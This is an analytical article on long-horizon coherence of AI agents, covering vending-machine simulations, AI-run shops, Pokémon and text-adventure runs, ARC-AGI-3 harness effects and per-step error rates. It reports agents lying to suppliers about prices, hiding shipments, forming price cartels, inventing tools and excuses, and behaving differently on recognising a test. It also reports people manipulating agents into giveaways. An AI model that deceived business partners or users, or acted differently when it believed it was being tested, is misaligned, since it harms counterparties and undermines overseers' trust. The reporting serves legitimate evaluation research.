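Whatever the cause, changing only the effort setting changed Opus 4.8's balance by a large amount. Comparisons between model generations in the table therefore depend on how each model was configured. A newer model can fall behind an older one because its highest effort setting works poorly with a limited context window.

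### What the balance measures once agents keep trading

In the first benchmark, an agent that derailed could lose months of sales, so avoiding derailment had a large effect on the result. In the second, models that trade steadily all year can still end with very different balances, because the prices they pay for goods depend mostly on bargaining and the choice of supplier.

Supplier prices alone can make a large difference to an agent's earnings. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, Opus 5.5 told another supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. An agent that sells twenty sodas a day at $2 earns $4,745 a year before fees if it buys them at $1.35, and $7,300 if it buys them at $1.00. A successful lie can therefore add $2,555 a year without any improvement in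 coherence.

Some of these lies required careful record-keeping, and an agent's notes can keep a dishonest plan going over a long episode as well as an honest one. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had agreed with a real supplier, multiplied them by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were what it had paid before. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, which made the deception a standing policy.

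However, a model doesn't have to be dishonest to reach a high balance. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more than any model known to have lied. Refunds also seem to have little effect on the balance. TechRepublic reported that across six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished first, and its refunds averaged about $109 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance in July.

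Price-fixing is possible only in the Arena, because a solo agent has no rivals. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Andon Labs treats this behaviour as a question of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, and reports it separately from the balances. It described Opus 4.8 as better aligned than its predecessors, even though the model earned less.

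The transcripts also show mistakes that can't be seen in the balance. Andon Labs says that models misremember prices all the time, so even models that earn thousands of dollars can be wrong about details of their business. To separate these errors from lies, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

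A model's beliefs about the test can also change its result. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because its customers were part of the simulation. Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price, a price elasticity and a base level of sales. As 新智元 recounts from Andon Labs' post, it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had built both kinds of problem into the simulation. But it also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Andon Labs considers its caution only one reason it finished twelfth. Knowing about the test may have hurt Fable 5.2, but a more confident model could use the same knowledge to set better prices. Either way, the model's balance would be a poorer guide to how it would run a business it believed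 to be real.

### The estimate of $63,000

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. This assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,712 including the starting $500. The other 63 days are presumably for finding suppliers and learning what sells. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of this estimate, and its profit averages $44 a day over the year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes from Andon Labs' estimate that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but no human was measured. The only published human result, $844 after 67 days, comes from the original simulation, which had no dishonest suppliers. If a skilled person could earn only half of Andon Labs' estimate, Gemini 4 Carbon would be at about 52% of the human level.

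The estimate is evidence that the simulation has room for higher scores, but it doesn't measure how much coherence the models lack. An agent could remember every order and pursue its goal all year, yet earn far less than $206 a day because it sold cheap drinks instead of a more profitable product.

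## The same kind of shop in the real world

Andon Labs built the first version of a real AI-run shop in about three days. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, Backlund and Petersson say they reused almost all of the original Vending-Bench code and replaced the simulated parts. Anthropic gave them space in its San Francisco office, where an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout for about a month in spring 2025.

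In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, change prices, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

The customers were the main difference. A formula sets how much customers buy in the simulation, whereas Anthropic's employees in the office could message Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service, to request products, haggle or try to trick it. Backlund had expected the agent to use sales figures to choose snacks, but most of the activity came from people ordering odd speciality items.

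### Losses and a lost identity

Claudius lost money. The shop's value fell most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a large batch and priced the cubes below what it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the neighboring staff fridge. These were errors of business judgement, since Claudius had the relevant facts or could easily have looked them up.

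Claudius also lost money by giving in to pressure from employees, who talked it into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items including a tungsten cube. Vending-Bench could not have revealed this weakness, because its customers never ask for a discount.

Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. This was a failure of coherence, because the shop had a real account and nobody was pressing the agent to name another. The discounts are harder to classify. An employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have forgotten the decision, or remembered it and given in to the next customer. Checking whether the decision was still in its context when it issued the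 next code would help to tell which.

The most serious lapse began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

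Claudius recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius then went back to running the shop, having replaced one false belief with another that happened to let it work. Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery in the simulation was sounder because it found its actual mistake.

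The episode also gives some reason to doubt that a human colleague could have stopped the simulated derailments, because when a colleague corrected Claudius, it at first became more suspicious. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but it notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

### Newer models and more software

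Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It had a web browser, reminders, software for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item.

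Anthropic found that forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Claudius had to check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. Such changes also reduce the coherence the job requires. An agent that always sees the purchase price of a tungsten cube doesn't have to remember it or think of looking it up. Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches that shared some memory, because a single agent had been jumping between about ten Slack conversations at once. The better results therefore don't show how much the model itself had improved at keeping track of a business.

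Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and control spending, but this addition was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which meant losing all the revenue from a sale. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

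When left alone at night, the two agents sometimes drifted from business into messages about "eternal transcendence". Petersson hypothesizes that after hours of conversation, their context windows contained mostly each other's words, so both fell back on habits from training. An agent that runs a simulated shop alone can't fail in this way, so adding a manager provided a check on discounts but also created a new risk to coherence.

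Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers a wider group of shops, seven machines that the company had installed at several AI and technology companies by August 2025. Agents running on six models had taken more than $14,000 in sales, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. In one "Happy Hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later estimated that its promises would cost about $493,000 against $40 in revenue. After a question about its finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

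The closest match to a simulated derailment involved a manager agent, also on Claude Sonnet 4, that was waiting for Andon Labs staff to process refunds. After half an hour without a reply, it declared a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. It only had to wait, but it treated the delay as a catastrophe, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done with its missing delivery in the simulation.

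Some failures combined confusion with pressure. When Claudius held a vote on a name for its new manager, an employee deliberately misled it into believing that the vote was for the job itself. Claudius then announced that a human had been elected chief executive.

By spring 2026, Latent Space's host called the office business profitable, and Backlund said that the latest Sonnet model was better at avoiding low quotes. The agents still coordinated imperfectly. Cash once ordered Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after buying it.

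### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement in phase two may have come from easier customers. Anthropic therefore let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reports that the business began with $1,000, with one agent running the kiosk and another acting as chief executive. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* attributes the bankruptcy to reporters who manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

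Anthropic published its encouraging results in the same month. The contrast suggests the profits in its own offices depended heavily on who the customers were, although the two businesses also differed in age and location. It is weaker evidence about coherence, because an agent could remember every conversation accurately and still give its stock away to anyone with a persuasive story.

### A shop and a café with human staff

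Andon Labs soon decided that vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, games, candles and snacks. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the shop's AI manager, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. The lease cost $7,500 a month.

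The shop lost around $13,000 in its first weeks, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna calculated that it needed to make about $500 a day to break even. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. These losses alone are weak evidence about coherence, because a well-organised human manager might also struggle to cover the rent by selling candles and board games. The rent is about $250 a day, compared with $2 a day for a simulated vending machine.

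Luna's mistakes with staff are better evidence. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. On a later weekend, people found the shop closed, and Luna said it was closing at weekends to give the team a break. Backlund and Petersson found that it had scheduled people to work. Luna had lost track of its scheduling tool and started keeping the rota in its own text files, which became a mess. It then made up a plausible reason for the closure. Opus 4.8 had created a similar problem in Vending-Bench 2 by keeping several overlapping notes about the state of its business.

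In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and acted only after a reminder. The dismissal may have been reasonable, but Luna would not have applied the shop's rules without that reminder.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which also opened in April, has an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported revenue, not profit, of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) for the first two weeks.

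Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the eggs and on 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The tomatoes look like poor judgement. The eggs would be a failure of coherence if Mona already knew what equipment the kitchen had, but if nobody had told it, its mistake was failing to ask.

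### Did the simulated results carry over?

In the earliest comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money on average in the original simulation, but its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money running a shop in Anthropic's office. Sonnet 3.5's bad runs ended when it stopped trading, while Sonnet 3.7 kept trading and lost money on metal cubes and discounts. One month in one office is too little evidence to show whether the newer model derailed less often.

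Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour in simulation more closely matches its behaviour in the real shop. In the start-up simulation YC-Bench, it broke a rule one turn after writing it, and in the San Francisco shop it scheduled staff in one place and then managed them from another. Both cases suggest that the model records information properly but doesn't reliably consult it when acting. The forgotten lateness policy fits this pattern, but it may have involved a different model, since Petersson told KTVU in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would switch models as better ones came out.

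The evidence on GPT-5 points to different weaknesses in simulation and in a real shop. In simulation, its close successor GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much. In a real shop, GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when Backlund challenged it, it invented a name and a list of inputs for the tool. Its story stayed consistent over several messages, but it had no such tool. Andon Labs interprets such inventions as attempts to please customers. For the café, the name Gemini alone isn't enough for a useful comparison, because balances on Vending-Bench 2 vary widely between Gemini models.

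Failure rates in the simulated and real shops can't be compared. Andon Labs can count every mistake in five simulated runs, but the public record of its real shops is mostly incidents that somebody found alarming or funny, and nobody has published how many rotas Luna got right.

Human help also hides some of the agents' errors. In one office, a customer copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The shop lost nothing, because a person had to approve the purchase. Moneywise reports that staff still approve Luna's significant purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna, says the agent turns to a human board when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. A simulated agent has nobody to ask, but it also doesn't face dozens of AI researchers trying to trick it.

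A fairer test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could run the phase two software with Sonnet 3.7, or let simulated customers haggle and lie while keeping the model and software fixed. Even then, an agent might behave differently if it recognised the simulation. Backlund says models are extremely good at recognising simulations, and that when Andon Labs told one model that its actions affected nobody, it behaved worse.

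## Playing video games from start to finish

A console game is a more controlled test than a shop, because the same program runs every time and no customer or colleague can step in. Many of the best-known attempts use Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores a large map, catches and trains creatures, and must win eight badges from "gym leaders" before the final battles.

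Much of the game consists of tasks whose benefits come hours later. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the model Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. It had to catch ten Pokémon, walk back to an assistant who gives out the move, catch a Pokémon that could learn it, swap that Pokémon into its team and teach it the move. Fights interrupt every stage, and the agent has to remember its goal after each one. It also has to remember places, such as where to find a key card and which route to take through an eleven-floor building full of locked doors to rescue a company president.

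Most actions in a long video game bring no reward. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) built a test on a later game, Pokémon Emerald, and set 15 milestones between the start and defeating the first gym leader. Agents need thousands of steps to get that far, so fewer than 1% of their steps reach a milestone. An agent walking in circles therefore gets much the same feedback as one crossing a forest towards the next town.

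### From the first house to the final battle

In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in Pokémon Red. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the harness gave the model a basic memory, images of the screen and functions for pressing buttons. Karten and colleagues report that the run took 35,000 actions. Earlier Sonnet models had become stuck near the beginning, and Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game starts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also reason at length before acting, which its predecessors couldn't, so better decisions may have contributed as much to its progress as better coherence.

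Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, streamed the run live and changed the harness as difficulties arose. Later that month he started a second run and left the harness unchanged throughout. The model finished in 406.5 hours, even though this run included a difficult optional dungeon. In the Safari Zone, where the player has 500 steps to reach two essential items, the model needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second. The second run used a newer version of the model and a harness that already contained Zhang's solutions to problems from the first, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone.

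Zhang's harness gave the model far more help than Anthropic's did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at reading the Game Boy screen, so the harness extracted information from the console's memory and passed it to the model as text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the model played about as well without them. The harness also mapped every tile the agent had explored and counted its visits to each one. Separate instances of Gemini planned routes and solved boulder puzzles.

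The harness therefore stored much of what the model would otherwise have had to remember, which made the game a weaker test of coherence. The model still had to choose its goals and keep to them. In another run, the model lost to the gym leader Misty, spent more than 24 hours training two creatures for a rematch, and won.

OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. This 64% drop suggests that GPT-5 wandered less, if a step meant the same thing in both runs.

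By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI describes the harness as "vision-only", which presumably means the model learned about the game only from images of the screen. If so, finishing the game is better evidence of progress than a lower step count, because the model did it without the text and maps that Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on.

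### Repeated actions and the search for tea

Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens, but once its context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of forming new plans. The Gemini report calls this observation anecdotal. Zhang's harness kept the context short by having the model summarise its actions every 100 turns and compress the summaries every 1,000.

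Summaries can preserve mistakes as easily as facts. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. While playing Blue, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data covered both versions of the puzzle, concluded several times that it had to find the tea. It spent many hours searching for the tea or trying to give it to the guard.

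The agent's memory made such false beliefs persist, though a lack of memory hadn't caused this one. The agent kept a list of goals as well as its summaries, and it reread both on later turns. When a mistake gets into several of these places, the agent keeps rereading it as if it were fact. The Gemini report calls this "context poisoning" and says it can take a very long time to undo.

Another instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns to catch such errors. But it was given the same context as the agent, and according to the report it was one source of the fixations. A reviewer that checked the console's memory instead would have had independent evidence.

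A belief of this kind is also harder to disprove than the mistaken beliefs in the vending machine runs. One look at the storeroom would have shown Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its delivery hadn't arrived, but failing to find the tea may only mean that it is somewhere else.

For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. It then avoided several false beliefs, though the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge.

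When its team was low on health, the agent repeatedly reasoned about the need to heal or escape. It sometimes stopped using its route planner entirely, even though the tool was still available. Viewers of the stream learned to recognise this pattern.

### Hours, steps and frames

The Pokémon runs don't form a league table, because they used different games, units and harnesses.

| Model | Game | Point reached | Reported length |
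|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | third badge | 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | end | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | end | 406.5 hours |
| o3 | Red | end | 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5 | Red | end | 6,470 steps |

The hours a model takes to play a game depend on how fast it responds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, acted much faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Zhang's harness but needed more actions to make progress. Action counts are also hard to compare between harnesses, because one action in Zhang's is a sequence of button presses, and other developers group button presses differently.

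Karten and colleagues ask whether Gemini 3 Pro, which finished the game in 173 hours, did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which reached Victory Road, a cave near the end. It is impossible to tell, because a difference between harnesses can look like a difference between models. For example, a harness with a route planner can get one model through a maze where another has to remember its own path. Each run is also a single playthrough, so luck may have helped.

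Cost is one reason developers don't run every model in every harness. In *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, the author balked at paying about $1,500 for the 50,000 steps Claude might need to get through Mt. Moon, an early cave.

Harnesses can matter more than models at the lower end of performance. Karten and colleagues organised a 2025 competition in which more than 100 teams competed in battles or tried to reach the first gym in Emerald. No leading model made more than trivial progress in Emerald without an elaborate harness. The model matters too, since the Gemini report shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro advanced much further than Flash with the same help.

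*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares newer models on the same task by counting the frames they need to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. Kimi K3 got stuck shortly after the start. At the Game Boy's speed of about 60 frames a second, Opus 5 needed roughly 45 minutes of game time and Grok 4.6 more than two hours.

The human record for the opening of Blue is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes, and Opus 5 took about four times as long. In the Emerald test, average players took 82 minutes to reach the first gym, about 4.6 times as long as the best speedrunner, who took 18. If the ratio is similar in Blue, Opus 5 played the opening about as efficiently as an average player.

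### Text adventures and a board game

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "go north" and reads what happens. Some take people more than 30 hours. The models had no extra help such as a notepad, map or summaries. They saw the entire history at every turn, for up to 500 turns, and could return to any earlier point in the game.

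The score is the share of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reached, averaged over all 25 games. Phan and colleagues also ran each model with the games' official hint booklets in its context.

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% |
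| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |

Without hints, GPT-5 got about seven percentage points further than o3, a much smaller gap than the Pokémon runs suggest. Hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, so many of its failures came from not knowing how to solve a puzzle, which limits how well the score measures coherence. The gain from hints also varied between models. Even with hints, DeepSeek R1 reached less than a quarter of the checkpoints, which could mean it was worse at finding and applying the right clue in a long document.

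In transcripts of *Zork I*, models incorrectly recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio, when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and couldn't find the way down, though they only had to reverse the directions they had used on the way up. The matchbook's location and the route up the cliff were still in the context, so an agent can lose track of the state without losing any text. Phan and colleagues also saw models repeat old actions as the history grew, as Zhang's agent had done.

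Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a newer benchmark, covers models into late 2026. It uses a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, which models are unlikely to have memorised. The agent plays the first five days of the campaign ten times. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so all ten would take 20 to 40 hours. The score, out of 21 objectives, is the better result from the last two playthroughs. The harness summarises the history when it reaches 250,000 tokens, and the agent can save specific lessons in a folder of notes.

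In July 2026, giving models ten playthroughs instead of two made no measurable difference or made them worse. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark that month, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Better notes are a plausible reason for the change, since the agents have little else to carry lessons from one playthrough to the next.

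Scores have also risen. Epoch AI reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best. Part of Astra's initial jump came from a card that let it skip much of the planning, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch AI has since banned the card. It compares the models with 13 people, mostly acquaintances of the benchmark's creators and their colleagues, so the human scores are only a rough guide.

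Using the same setting for every model can favour some over others. Epoch AI compared summarising at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was about 90% full. With the earlier summaries, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference equals between two and three objectives, so using either threshold for both models would have put one at a disadvantage. Epoch AI now gives the Fable models their own threshold and runs all the others at 250,000.

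### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large such an effect can be. The games are played on a two-dimensional grid and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number needed by people who had never seen the games.

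Earlier models did very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 identified by the fourth step that one button rotated a container, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to paint the required pattern, and it scored 0%. ARC Prize concluded that the models could identify the effect of an action but couldn't use it to work out correctly how the game worked.

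OpenAI instead suggested that its own models scored low because of two settings in the official harness. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

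OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 also suggest that the harness is at fault. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports results on games that aren't public. In the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between turns and compact long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

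| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

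The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each harness, but they come from different effort levels. The gap is about 36 percentage points at maximum effort in both harnesses and more than 80 at low effort. The adapter was cheaper at every level. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

The model and the games were the same, so the gap can't come from a difference in underlying ability. Astra could solve nearly every game, but in the Standard harness it failed many because it had lost something it had already worked out. The lower score therefore measures the narrower skill of writing notes good enough to replace everything else the model forgets.

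Astra was fairly good at this. It invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. More reasoning generally raised its score in the Standard harness, perhaps because the model wrote better notes or could reconstruct more of what it had lost. In the adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

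The adapter still scored 61.5 points higher with reasoning switched off, when there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that the way it handled the rest of the history had a large effect of its own. Running Astra with retained reasoning but no compaction, and then with compaction but no retained reasoning, would show which of the two changes mattered more.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that tests should match how people actually use its models. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different questions. Results with the adapter better indicate what an agent built on Astra can do today. Measuring progress between models requires results from the same harness.

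TNW found that press coverage, including its own, had ignored this distinction by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The harness can't explain that improvement, which is still very large for models released within the same few months. GPT-5.6 Sol also remained far behind Astra when OpenAI gave it retained reasoning and compaction, although that test used the public games.

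The 99.9% doesn't show that Astra would stay coherent for a simulated year. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In these games, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, so a rule Astra has worked out stays true. In a simulated shop, a reliable supplier can go out of business.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict the patrols. It then added a program that compared its predictions with what had happened on the screen. Astra built this check against losing track of the game's state itself, as the harness only let it run code.

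## Long sequences of simple steps

Simulated shops and video games test many skills at once, so a bad result may have little to do with coherence. Some researchers therefore use tasks in which every step is easy and only the number of steps makes the task hard.

Per-step accuracy, *p*, is the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. If errors are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the task length that the model completes half the time, ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

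| Per-step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and about ten times the task length. On a test of single questions, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would look negligible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of the tasks that models can complete is still growing fast.

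### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests execution, the ability to carry out a plan correctly, by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan is given as a series of words. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, a model that receives the two words in turn should answer 40 and then 25.

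The first tests used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step.

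Models that reason before answering did far better. In a second test, each model received a whole list of words at once and had to give the total. The table shows the longest list that each model added up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the per-step accuracy that would produce this result under the formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied per-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
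| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't complete more than six steps. The implied accuracies count a step as correct if the model fixed its mistake while reasoning, so its raw error rate may have been higher.

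Adding the numbers is a weak test of tracking a changing state, because a model could in principle add them in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with small matrices to multiply, where the order matters. Written reasoning again made a large difference, and without it the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

### How past errors lead to new ones

To find out why accuracy falls during a run, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

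Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost none of this loss. But even these models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

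Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, which may be why the errors had no influence.

Deleting older turns also helped the models that didn't reason. This works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. A shopkeeping agent can't discard its old emails as safely. But self-conditioning may be one reason agents in the start-up simulation often did worse when they could see more past turns.

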